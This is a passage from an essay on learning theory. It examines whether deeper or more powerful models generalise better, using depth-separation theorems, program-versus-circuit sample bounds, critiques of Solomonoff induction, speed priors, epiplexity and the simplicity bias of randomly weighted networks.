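Håstad's theorem is about AND and OR gates, so it does not show that neural networks, whose units are stronger, need depth to compute parity. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of 1,024 bits using 1,024 threshold units. The first unit switches on if the input contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. If the input contains seven ones, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and an even number of ones gives 0. The theorem also does not show that natural data contain anything like parity. Flipping any bit changes the parity, whereas changing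 one pixel in a photograph of a cat hardly ever turns it into a photograph of something else.

Matus Telgarsky's 2016 result applies to neural networks directly. It uses the tent map, a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as the input goes from ½ to 1. Two units that replace negative numbers with zero can compute it:

*T*(*x*) = 2 max(0, *x*) − 4 max(0, *x* − ½).

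Feeding the output back into the same function gives two tents side by side, and each further repetition doubles the number of tents. After ten repetitions the graph is a sawtooth with 512 teeth and 1,024 straight pieces. A network with ten layers of two units each, 20 in total, can produce it. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend to the graph, so the same sawtooth takes 1,023 units. Twenty repetitions take 40 units in the deep network and more than a million in the network with one hidden layer.

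Approximating the sawtooth is no easier, because a straight piece that stretches across many teeth is on the wrong side of the halfway line for about half its length. Telgarsky extended the argument to intermediate depths. For every *k*, there is a network with about *k*³ layers and a few units per layer that a network with about *k* layers can approximate well only if it has around 2ᵏ units.

However, the sawtooth depends on very fine details of its input. If the input is written as a binary fraction, then after ten repetitions, whether the output is above ½ depends only on whether the tenth and eleventh binary digits differ. An ordinary digital photograph records each colour of each pixel to eight binary digits, so this function would depend only on digits that the camera did not record. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* similarly objects that such constructions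 pack what amounts to a large number of inputs into the fine digits of a few, and that trained networks do not usually learn them. It cites Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, who found that the average number of straight pieces in a network's function is far below the maximum that the network could express.

The essay lists many other functions for which deep networks are exponentially smaller than shallow ones, including products of sums, certain polynomials and some families of differential equations. It argues that most of these are too specific to reveal much about realistic tasks individually, but notes that most break into smaller operations done in sequence. Adding a long list of numbers has this structure too, since someone who can add two numbers can add any quantity of them by repeating the step, without memorising an answer for every possible list. This makes it plausible that depth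 shortens descriptions of real tasks that people solve in steps, but it doesn't show how many real tasks are like that or how many steps they need.

### Turing machines compared with circuits

A circuit has no loops, however many layers it has. Pinon and colleagues ask how much data a learner could save by using full programs instead. They compare two learners that each pick the shortest description that fits the examples. One describes functions as programs for a Turing machine, and the other as circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. The function to learn takes *n* bits and returns one bit. The comparison ignores the time each learner spends searching, so it does not address premise 3.

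The results also hold for simple neural networks. If a network stores its numbers to a fixed precision, a small circuit can carry out each of its operations, and a small network can compute each logic gate in a circuit. The descriptions of the network and the equivalent circuit therefore differ in length by at most a constant factor.

Pinon and colleagues define the gain from using programs as the number of examples the circuit learner needs, divided by the number the program learner needs. They choose the function and source of inputs that make this ratio largest, considering only functions with reasonably short programs. A large gain therefore means that the program learner needs far fewer examples on at least one problem, but not necessarily on a typical one.

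Moving from circuits to programs can't make descriptions much longer, because a program can contain a circuit and fixed-length instructions for running it. The instructions add noticeably to the length only when the circuit is short. Pinon and colleagues prove that the program learner never needs more than a constant times the number of examples that the bound guarantees is enough for circuits. This supports the argument for stronger models. A richer language can express many more functions, but it doesn't have to make generalisation much worse, because the learner prefers short descriptions.

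The possible gain is very large if programs have unlimited running time. Pinon and colleagues prove that, for functions of *n* bits, it can be at least a constant times 2ⁿ/*n*. Their program goes through all these functions in a fixed order and finds, for each one, the shortest circuit that agrees with it on at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of inputs. It stops at the first function for which even that circuit is extremely long, then computes that function. The program is short for every *n*, but for 20-bit inputs and an *ε* of 10%, any circuit that agrees with the function on at least 90% of inputs takes at least about 557,000 bits.

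Such a function must exist because there are fewer small circuits than functions. Claude Shannon used a similar count in 1949 to prove that most functions of *n* bits need around 2ⁿ/*n* gates. But nobody could run the program, because for 20-bit inputs the number of functions on its list has more than 300,000 digits. Pinon and colleagues acknowledge this practical limitation and then restrict the running time.

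### When programs have to run in reasonable time

Suppose a program may take at most about *n*ᶜ steps, for some fixed *c* greater than one. For parity, the gain then grows faster than *n* to any power below one. The number of examples the program learner needs does not depend on *n*, because the same short program works for every length.

The circuit learner needs more examples because small circuits can fit small datasets. A circuit can distinguish *m* examples by checking one bit at a time, then return the recorded answer for each, using a number of gates proportional to *m*. With too few examples, the learner therefore picks a circuit that fits the data perfectly but is too small to read every input bit. Flipping an unread bit changes the parity but not the circuit's answer, so the circuit is right on exactly half of all inputs.

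This argument gives a more modest result, but it shows an actual difference in the number of examples, whereas the figures of 2,100 and 794,000 were only guarantees. The saving in bits is larger. It grows at least as fast as *n* log *n*, because a circuit needs about *n* gates and specifying each gate's inputs takes about log *n* bits.

A time limit also caps the savings. A Turing machine that runs for *t* steps converts into a circuit with about *t* log *t* gates by laying out its steps in order. The number of gates also grows in proportion to the program's length, and specifying each gate's inputs adds another logarithmic factor. With a time limit of *n*ᶜ steps, the circuit's description is therefore at most about *n*ᶜ log² *n* times as long as the program's. This factor also limits the gain that the bits-to-examples bound can prove, though the true gain could be larger if the program learner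 needs far fewer examples than the bound guarantees.

The cap partly supports Jacot's expectation that small circuits and short programs will mostly predict equally well, because a program that runs for only a few steps cannot be very much shorter than the best circuit.

For a thousand-bit input and programs that run for about *n*² steps, the lower limit is around a thousand and the upper limit is around a hundred million, ignoring constants. Narrowing this range is as hard as some famous problems about circuits.

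### Why nobody has closed the gap

Suppose someone used the bound to prove a gain that grows like *n*¹·¹ or faster. Then there would be functions with short, fast programs whose shortest circuits are longer by about that factor. A universal function takes a program and an input, and runs the program on that input. Fixing the program turns any circuit for the universal function into a circuit for that program, so if the program needs a large circuit, the universal function does too. Since the universal function can be computed in polynomial time, this would show that some problem in P needs circuits whose size grows faster than *n* to some power greater than one.

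When Pinon and colleagues wrote, the best lower bounds for any specific problem in P, or even in the larger class NP, were only multiples of *n*. (NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.) For circuits whose gates can compute any function of two bits, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* gives the record for a specific function as about 3.1*n* gates, and a recent preprint raises it to 3.5*n*. That is 3,500 gates for a thousand-bit input, but by Shannon's count, most functions of a thousand bits need a number of gates with about 300 digits. The proven gains are small because researchers can prove so little about circuits, so they are weak evidence that the real gains are small.

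In April 2026, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) still listed finding a specific function that needs more than any fixed multiple of *n* gates as an open problem. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reports that Weis has since proved that some problem in P needs that many. In Pinon and colleagues' encoding, a program for such a problem saves more bits than any fixed multiple of *n* log *n* at some input lengths, which is more than their parity argument gives.

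This does not settle their question, which needs circuit size to grow like *n* to a power above one. For example, *n* log *n* eventually exceeds every constant multiple of *n* but grows more slowly than *n*¹·¹. A saving in bits also does not always reduce the number of examples a learner needs. A learner that can accept 10% error may find a much smaller circuit that is right 90% of the time, and Weis's theorem does not rule this out.

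Proving that the gains are small would be just as remarkable. Pinon and colleagues show that if the gain grows no faster than roughly *n* under every polynomial time limit on the programs, then P is not equal to NP. They prove the contrapositive. If P were equal to NP, P would contain problems that circuits with *n*² gates cannot even approximate, and a short program for one of these would give a gain of at least about *n*².

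They also show what follows if some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size, which researchers assume when trying to remove random choices from algorithms. One can apply such a problem to only a few bits of an input of length *n*, with the number of bits proportional to log *n* and the rest set to zero. A program can then solve the problem quickly, because exponential time in log *n* is polynomial time in *n*, but the circuits are still large. Using more bits makes the gain exceed any chosen power of *n*, but requires a longer time limit. If the assumption is true, stronger models can save a great deal of data on some problems with fast programs. The proof again uses problems built for the purpose.

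None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other hardness results assumed. The hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. Håstad's and Telgarsky's theorems are unconditional, and the conditional results of Pinon and colleagues rest on other assumptions. If anything, faster algorithms for logic problems help prove that circuits are weak. *Local reductions* (2013) had already connected the failure of the hypothesis with lower bounds on circuit size, though for a much larger class of problems than P.

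### Writing a repeated operation once

Pinon and colleagues study the simplest kind of neural network, in which the description lists every weight separately. They leave convolutional and recurrent networks for later work. Those networks use the same weights in many places (weight sharing), and a description needs to list each shared weight only once.

A convolutional network, for example, may slide a filter of 3 × 3 weights over an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The filter fits in 900 positions, so using separate weights for each position would mean recording 8,100 numbers. Sharing the weights reduces this to nine, although the computer does the same amount of arithmetic.

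Sharing removes most of the circuit's disadvantage on parity. The four gates that combine two bits take about 32 bits to describe, and the number of repetitions, 1,023, takes another ten. If we allow 100 bits in total, to include connecting each copy to the next, the bound requires about 740 examples instead of 794,000. The circuit still has the same 4,092 gates, but the description language now has an instruction to repeat. A recurrent network that applies one small block to each bit in turn can be described this way, and so can Telgarsky's sawtooth, where every layer is a copy of the tent map. More generally, Ruffini (2016), in *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity*, points out that functions with a short rule and many steps benefit from loops, while a function with no regularity needs a lookup table in any network.

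Sharing helps only where the same operation is useful in many places. If each of the 900 positions in the image needed a different filter, a network with one shared filter could not represent the function.

Chatterjee and Sudijono build repetition into their theorem about the shortest network. Their programming language has whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if statements and loops that run a set number of times. They convert each program into an ordinary feedforward network, which passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each variable gets its own unit, and each simple statement becomes one or two layers. A loop becomes a block of layers, copied as many times as the loop could need to run. If the loop should stop earlier, a switch makes the remaining copies pass the variables along unchanged. Because the copies are identical, the description can give the block once,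 with the number of repetitions. Going from a thousand copies to a million adds only about ten binary digits to the description.

For a program with *L* statements and *V* variables, whose values never exceed *B*, the length of the network's description is at most a constant times *L*³*V*² log *B*. The rest of the proof is close to the earlier argument that converted description length into a number of training examples. Few networks have descriptions that short, so two of them that disagree on many inputs are unlikely to agree on the whole training sample. The network built from the program and the shortest network that fits the data both have such short descriptions and agree on the training sample, so they probably agree on nearly all new inputs. With *m* training examples, the shortest network's expected error is at most a constant times *L*³*V*² ln *B* / *m*.

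The main example is recognising prime numbers. A program with 11 statements and 9 variables can do this by multiplying every pair of numbers from 2 up to *x* and checking whether any product equals *x*. For numbers up to *N*, the variables never exceed *N*². The training data contains only random numbers labelled as prime or not prime, with no information about multiplication. The shortest network that fits enough of these examples will still classify most new numbers correctly.

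The network is of interest only if it does better than one that always answers "not prime". About one in 41 numbers up to 10¹⁸ is prime, so always answering no gives an error of about 2.4%. If the unspecified constant in the theorem were 1, the bound would guarantee an error of at most 1% after about 900 million examples, which is about one in a billion of the numbers in the range. For numbers up to a million, the same calculation gives about 300 million examples, enough for the learner to have seen practically every number hundreds of times. The theorem is therefore informative only when the range is very large, because the description grows with the logarithm of *N* while the number of possible inputs grows with *N*.

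The network in the proof is also far too deep to build. Multiplication is a loop in this language, so the program has three nested loops, and the network repeats each of them *N*² + 1 times. For numbers up to 100, that means about a trillion copies of the innermost block. The shortest network that fits the data might be much shallower, but the theorem does not guarantee this. It shows that a large network can still generalise well if a short description generates its weights.

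Chatterjee and Sudijono note that the guarantee extends to networks whose descriptions are slightly longer than the one built from the program, so a learner does not have to find the shortest. They also allow for mistakes in the training labels. If a fraction *ρ* of the labels is wrong and the learner picks the shortest network that fits every label, including the wrong ones, the network's error on new data is at most a constant multiple of *ρ* plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows.

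## Whether the shortest program is the right ideal

A program's length depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which program is shortest and reverse a prediction. Premise 1, that the shortest program fitting the data predicts new data best, is therefore incomplete without a specified language.

### How a contrived language favours an odd rule

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two Python programs that both begin by printing ten zeros. A two-line program prints zeros forever, while a six-line program switches to ones after the tenth zero. Because the first program is shorter, Solomonoff induction in Python should assign a higher probability to another zero than to a one.

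Now suppose that someone alters Python so that any program beginning with the bit 0 prints ten zeros and then ones for ever, and any program beginning with the bit 1 runs the rest as ordinary Python. Every ordinary Python program becomes one bit longer, so the program for endless zeros grows from 160 bits to 161 and has a weight of 2⁻¹⁶¹. But the odd sequence now has a one-bit program with a weight of 1/2. After ten zeros, Solomonoff induction in this language is therefore almost certain that a one comes next. The designer could have chosen ten million zeros instead of ten, and the odd program would still take one bit.

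Neth connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Whether "green" or "grue" is the simpler description depends on which words the language starts with.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They consider this a problem only for short sequences, and suggest lengthening the sequence by putting existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data. This helps if the machine was fixed beforehand, but a designer who knew the whole sequence could still design a machine to suit it.

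### What the invariance theorem guarantees

For any two universal languages *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every sequence *x*,

|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is the invariance theorem. Putting an interpreter for *V* in front of a program in *V* turns it into a program in *U*. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program, so *c* need be no larger than the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

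Similar reasoning limits how much worse one Solomonoff predictor can do than another. The altered Python gives every sequence at least half the probability that ordinary Python gives it, so recording a sequence with its predictions takes at most one extra bit in total. This holds even for endless zeros. The altered predictor does very badly on the eleventh digit, but it gave the first ten zeros a much higher probability. The eleventh zero rules out the odd program, and the two predictors agree exactly from then on. So two predictors can have similar total losses even if one of them does very badly on the only prediction that someone needs.

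Neth explains that any two Solomonoff predictors converge as the data grow, except on a set of sequences to which they give probability zero. Sterkenburg points out that the difference in complexity per digit shrinks towards zero if someone fixes two languages and then lets a sequence grow, but can be as large as they like if they pick the languages after fixing the sequence.

With finite data, the constant can cancel the advantage of loops. Under the earlier bound, a 300-bit program for the parity of 1,024 bits needed about 2,100 examples. If the program must include a 100,000-bit interpreter, the bound rises to about 695,000 examples, close to the 794,000 for a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates.

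### Whether shortness does any work

The main argument for Solomonoff induction is that it eventually learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg argues that this success does not depend on preferring short programs. Suppose a predictor averages over many others and gives predictor *i* a weight of *w*ᵢ. It assigns any sequence at least *w*ᵢ times the probability that predictor *i* does, so it needs at most log₂(1/*w*ᵢ) more bits to encode the sequence. If the weight is one in a thousand, the difference is at most about ten bits.

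This guarantee doesn't depend on program length. Even if a 1,000-bit program had a weight of 1/4 and a 10-bit program had a weight of one in a million, the average would still learn every computable pattern, as long as every program had some weight. Sterkenburg adds that one can define the same family of Solomonoff predictors without weighting programs by their length.

A weak preference for short programs is unavoidable, though. The weights add up to at most one, so only finitely many programs can have a weight above any positive level, and all programs beyond some length must fall below it. But that length could be a million bits, and the argument does not settle which of two particular programs has more weight.

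Sterkenburg also objects to treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical methods approximate. Any computable method, even one that always predicts 0, counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. Sutskever's suggestion that large networks approximate the ideal compressor therefore has little content until he specifies a universal machine, and choosing one amounts to choosing an inductive bias.

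The same problem arises when researchers present networks' bias towards simple functions as evidence for Solomonoff induction. Mingard and colleagues (2025) measured simplicity with a standard compression algorithm, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg finds the bias itself interesting, but sees little use in calling it a proxy for a universal one. It is more useful to ask which data suit this bias.

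### Computable versions need not agree

Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma from Neth, who shows that two replies made by defenders of Solomonoff induction conflict. The first reply, to the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, is that the predictors converge. The second, to the objection that no computer can run the method, is that computers can approximate it.

By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then their predictions need not converge with more data. In an extreme case, one predictor treats every digit as a fair coin toss and another is certain every digit will be 0. Both are computable, and they disagree forever on an endless sequence of zeros. Defenders could insist that all acceptable approximations rule out the same sequences, but that would be the kind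 of substantive assumption about the world that the method was meant to avoid.

Neth considers the reply that the approximations are only tools for estimating the true Solomonoff probabilities. But any physical reasoner can plausibly act only on computable probabilities. This is certainly true of neural networks, so the effect of their built-in language may never disappear.

The bounds on the number of examples still hold, because they require only that the true function be short in some code fixed in advance, which need not be a universal language. Premise 1 is therefore easier to defend as the empirical claim that the patterns people care about have short descriptions in some code that one can specify in advance.

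### Length relative to existing information

Ebtekar and colleagues, who list Sterkenburg and Neth among the critics, agree that any preference can count as a simplicity preference in some language. They propose measuring length relative to all the information a learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command to produce it, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

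Formally, they give a universal computer *U* access to a tape *q* that holds this information, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. *M*^q is the Solomonoff predictor whose programs can read *q*, and *μ*_p is a rival predictor with code *p*. The loss *L* is the number of bits needed to record the data *x* using a predictor's probabilities. The theorem is

*L*(*M*^q, *x*) − *L*(*μ*_p, *x*) ≤ *MI*^q(*p* : *x*) + constant,

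where *MI*^q(*p* : *x*) is the number of bits that *M*^q would save on *x* if it could read *p* as well as *q*, and the constant depends only on *U*. In words, a rival can beat the Solomonoff predictor only by about as much as its code reveals about the data beyond what *q* already contains. The proof is short. A predictor that can read both *p* and *q* can run the rival's code, so it does about as well as the rival, and losing access to *p* costs *MI*^q(*p* : *x*) by definition.

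Suppose *x* lists the winner of each of next year's thousand matches. A rival with the results in its code could be up to a thousand bits ahead, but nobody can write that code today. A second theorem shows that using a short program to generate the code would help little on average. If an *r*-bit program generates the rival's code from *q* and random bits, that code contains on average at most about *r* bits of new information about *x*.

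This explains what is wrong with the altered Python. An interpreter for ordinary Python is already on the Web, so using it takes only a short pointer, whereas a program in the altered language would first have to describe the alteration. Similarly, in the 0-to-18 example, people had the straight line before they saw the data, but not the rival family. But the theorem holds from every vantage point, including that of a learner whose only language was the altered Python, and that learner would still expect a one after ten zeros. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee good predictions, and claim only that no realistic alternative would be much better.

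The theorem also assumes unlimited computation, and the paper does not address the trade-off between time and data. Every computable predictor can fall infinitely far behind some other predictor that takes about the same time to run. One can approximate *M*^q by running all programs in parallel and giving each *n*-bit program a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the time, but a 100-bit program would then run about 10³⁰ times slower than it does alone. This ideal cannot show whether a deeper network is worth having, because depth matters only to learners with limited computation.

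The theorem also covers only losses measured in bits, where an uncertain predictor can split its probability between the possible digits. If the predictor has to name the next digit and is scored by its number of mistakes, there is some sequence on which it is wrong every time. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

### Charging for running time

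Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts time as well as length:

*Kt*(*x*) = min over programs *p* that output *x* of [length of *p* + log₂(running time of *p*)].

Doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the program. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) uses a related idea to define the speed prior, a set of weights for prediction. It starts from the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes longer than time *t* to compute should be inversely proportional to *t*. His *The New AI* (2003) presents the prior as a measure of the fastest way to describe an object instead of the shortest.

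Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's speed prior gives a program of length *l* and running time *t* a weight of 2⁻²ˡ/*t*. Their own variant uses 2⁻ˡ/*t*. Doubling the running time halves the weight in both. Each extra bit of length halves the weight in their variant, as it does in Solomonoff induction, but quarters it in Schmidhuber's prior. Schmidhuber's prior therefore penalises length more heavily than Solomonoff induction does.

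They also prove that both priors predict well when the data are easy to compute. If a program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. The variant also has a guarantee for random data whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, but it was an open question whether Schmidhuber's prior has one too. Unlike Solomonoff induction, both priors are computable, but the known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Filan and colleagues prove that neither is computable in polynomial time. Putnam's argument applies to both priors as well, so they never learn some patterns that are computable but slow to compute. Their weights also still depend on the programming language.

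Measuring complexity by circuit size penalises running time much more heavily than Levin's measure does. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a Turing machine with five states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Its ten rules fit into 50 bits. Levin's measure adds about 25 bits for the running time, whereas a circuit that carried out the steps one by one would need at least 47 million gates. One six-state machine, which takes about 60 bits to describe, runs so long that even the logarithm of its running time is too large to write out. By program length alone, that machine would be only ten bits more complex than the five-state one.

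### A case where programs and circuits disagree

Suppose a learner has to find a rule for 1,024-bit strings, but every training string has 100 random bits followed by 924 zeros. Each string is labelled by whether its number of ones is even. The parity of the whole string and the parity of its first 100 bits both fit every example. Suppose also that an instruction to stop after 100 bits adds ten bits to the program.

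| Rule | Program length | Length plus log₂ of steps | AND, OR and NOT gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 1,024 bits | 300 bits | 310 bits | 4,092 |
| Parity of the first 100 bits | 310 bits | 317 bits | 396 |

The shortest program reads the whole string, and Levin's measure also favours doing so, though by a smaller margin. The smallest circuit, however, doesn't use the last 924 bits, and by Schnorr's theorem no circuit design can change how the circuits rank by size.

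Both rules are always right on new strings from the same source, as Jacot expects, but they disagree half the time on random strings of the full length. If the label depends on the whole string, the learner that prefers short programs passes this out-of-distribution test and the one that prefers small circuits fails. If it depends only on the first 100 bits, the results are reversed. The program for the whole-string rule is only ten bits shorter than the other, so a language with a short instruction for "the first 100 bits" could reverse the short-program learner's choice.

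The value of extra computational power depends on which of these measures a learner should minimise. If only program length matters, the choice of universal language changes the shortest program's length by at most a constant, and any amount of extra running time is justified if it shortens the program. Under Levin's measure, a program that runs a thousand times longer is preferable only if it is more than about ten bits shorter. If the learner should minimise circuit size, extra layers help only when they reduce the total number of gates, and a repeated layer adds as many gates as a new one of the same size.

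### Structure that a learner with limited time can find

Levin's measure counts the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed, perhaps 256 bits, into a long string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist. A program that contains the seed is short and fast, so a million bits of output have a low *Kt*, but someone who sees only the output has no feasible way to find that program.

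Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore define complexity for a source of data *X*, which may use any seed, and not for a single string. Among all probabilistic models *P* that run within a time limit *T*, they choose the one that minimises

length of *P* + expected value of log₂(1/*P*(*X*)).

This is minimum description length with a time limit. The chosen model's length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can extract. The remaining bits, which look random to that observer, are the time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that, under any polynomial time limit, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as coin tosses, while its epiplexity is close to a constant.

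They illustrate the difference with rule 30 and two other cellular automata that have equally short programs, training transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The transformers quickly learned rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. On rule 54, the transformers improved slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high. These measurements are estimates from training curves, and two estimation methods can give values that differ severalfold, although they usually rank datasets similarly.

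A further experiment on rule 54 compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the step-by-step model did worse. Above a certain amount, its total description length suddenly fell below the direct model's, and so did its epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues think it had probably learned the short updating rule and was applying it repeatedly, while the direct model had to learn about the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when they collide. The argument for stronger models predicts this result, but it happened only once the model had enough computation to run the short program.

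Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon in natural data, where more computation should usually reveal more structure and so lead to a longer program. A higher time limit can never increase the minimum total length of program and data, because every model that was fast enough before still is. But the program's share of the total can grow. Suppose a weak model needs 1 million bits for the program and 900 million for the data, while a strong one needs 5 million and 850 million. The strong model's program is five times as long, but its total is 46 million bits shorter. Premise 2 should therefore be about the total, since a stronger model that compresses real data better may well have learned a longer program.

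A longer program may also help on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves first and others on the same games with the final position first. Putting the final position first made the data harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the models that saw the final position first did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it. The experiment varied the order of the data, not the power of the model, so it is only indirect evidence about stronger models.

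## Whether trained networks favour short programs

Gradient descent lowers the training error but does not directly minimise a program's size in gates or bits. If training finds short programs, as premise 3 requires, the preference must have another source. It could come from the way weights translate into functions, or from a penalty on large weights that designers often add.

### The same network with real and random labels

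Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifier on real labels and on shuffled labels, and it generalised well only with the real ones. It could represent the same functions in both cases, so expressivity can't explain the difference.

Wilson quotes Zhang and colleagues, who later proposed that a good measure of generalisation must give different values for real and random labels. Two standard measures, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, fail this test because they depend on which labels a network could fit, regardless of the weights training chose. Guarantees based on description length can pass it. Wilson cites Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, who obtained a meaningful guarantee for a network trained on handwritten digits with real labels, but not for one trained on random labels.

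Like neural networks, kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples, can memorise random labels and yet do well on CIFAR-10, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Wilson reports the same of a Gaussian process, a related method that assigns a probability to every possible function. It fitted all of its CIFAR-10 training labels even after researchers altered some of them, and its test accuracy declined steadily as they altered more. Histograms can also approximate practically any function, but they generalise badly. How well a learner generalises therefore depends on which function it picks from the enormous number that fit the training data.

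### Simple functions correspond to more weight settings

Consider a network with one input, *x*, and two units. Each unit multiplies *x* by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by a second weight. The network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs. If each of the four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, the weights have 81 possible settings, but the network can compute only 13 different functions.

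| Function | Units it needs | Weight settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 29 |
| max(0, *x*) and its three mirror images | 1 | 10 each |
| *x*, −*x*, the absolute value of *x*, and its negative | 2 | 2 each |
| 2 max(0, *x*) and its three mirror images | 2 | 1 each |

A function that needs only one unit gets extra settings because there are five ways to switch the other unit off. Choosing the weights at random would therefore produce max(0, *x*) five times as often as the absolute value of *x*. But the straight line *f*(*x*) = *x* also gets only two settings, because this network needs two bent pieces to form it, and most people would call the line simpler than max(0, *x*). The network is biased towards functions that need few units, and these are only sometimes the functions people would call simple.

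Lucius Bushnaq's 2025 essay *From SLT to AIT* describes the same effect for programs. Suppose a universal machine takes 100-bit strings as input. If a program is 20 bits long, the machine never reads the other 80 bits, so 2⁸⁰ strings run that program. Only 2⁷⁰ strings run a given 30-bit program. A random string is therefore 1,024 times as likely to run the shorter program, although nobody has built in a preference for short ones.

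Each setting of a network's weights is a program, and some of these programs are effectively shorter than others, even though all take the same number of bits to store (the number of weights times the bits per weight). The 100-bit strings also have the same length, but they differ in how many of their bits affect the output. Similarly, a network with most of its units switched off computes something that a much smaller network could. This helps answer the objection that training cannot favour short programs because all settings of the weights are equally long.

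### A theorem about narrow teachers

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem based on this sort of count in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. Their learner draws weights at random until its network, the student, labels every training example correctly. They assume that some other network, the teacher, labels every possible input correctly and has as many layers as the student but far fewer units in each.

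Let *p* be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. The learner will need about 1/*p* draws at most, so in effect it chooses from about 1/*p* candidates that do not depend on the data. The earlier argument about 2ᴷ hypotheses then works with 1/*p* in place of 2ᴷ. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the student's error is below *ε* if the number of examples is more than

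[ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/*δ*)] / *ε*.

In an example with 100 inputs and one hidden layer, the teacher has 10 hidden units and the student has 1,000, which gives the student 101,000 weights. The student computes the teacher's function if ten of its units copy the teacher's, which fixes 1,010 weights, and the other 990 units have outgoing weights of zero, which fixes 990 more. The remaining 99,000 weights can take any value. So *p* is at least the probability that those 2,000 weights take the required values. If each weight has 16 possible values, that probability is 16⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and about 56,000 examples are enough for 10% error with *δ* at 1%. Counting all 101,000 weights would raise this to 2.8 million examples.

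Doubling the student to 2,000 units still raises the figure to about 83,000, whereas a learner restricted to ten units would need about 28,000. The theorem explains how a large network can avoid most of the penalty for its size, but it gives no reason to expect a wider network to do better than a narrow one.

Design matters more in networks with several hidden layers. In an ordinary network, each unit that copies the teacher must have zero weights from every spare unit in the layer below, which fixes many more weights. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit an extra scaling factor largely avoids this, because setting that one factor to zero switches off the whole unit. For two adjacent layers of 1,000 units, with teacher layers of ten, the number of fixed values falls from 10,010 to 2,100. Both networks can represent the same functions, but the one with scaling factors has a much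 better guarantee.

Nobody knows whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would account for the 25% test error of a standard 50-layer classifier on ImageNet if a teacher with about 159,000 weights existed. They can't check whether one exists, and ordinary training might not find it if it did. They also point out that a narrow network needs depth to represent a complicated function. If so, depth could help generalisation by making narrow teachers possible, which is a version of premise 2.

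Drawing weights at random is infeasible for more than a few dozen examples. In experiments of that size, Chiang and colleagues found that networks drawn this way generalised about as well as trained ones, which suggests that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias.

### Weakening the bias without changing the network

Mingard and colleagues measured the bias directly in networks small enough to study exhaustively. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and took seven bits as input. There are 128 possible inputs, so 128 output bits describe each function completely, and the networks can represent all 2¹²⁸ functions.

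In one experiment, researchers drew 100 million random settings of a network's weights and recorded which function each one computed. They estimated each function's complexity by running a Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which looks for repeated stretches, on its list of outputs. The probability of drawing a function fell roughly exponentially as its estimated complexity increased.

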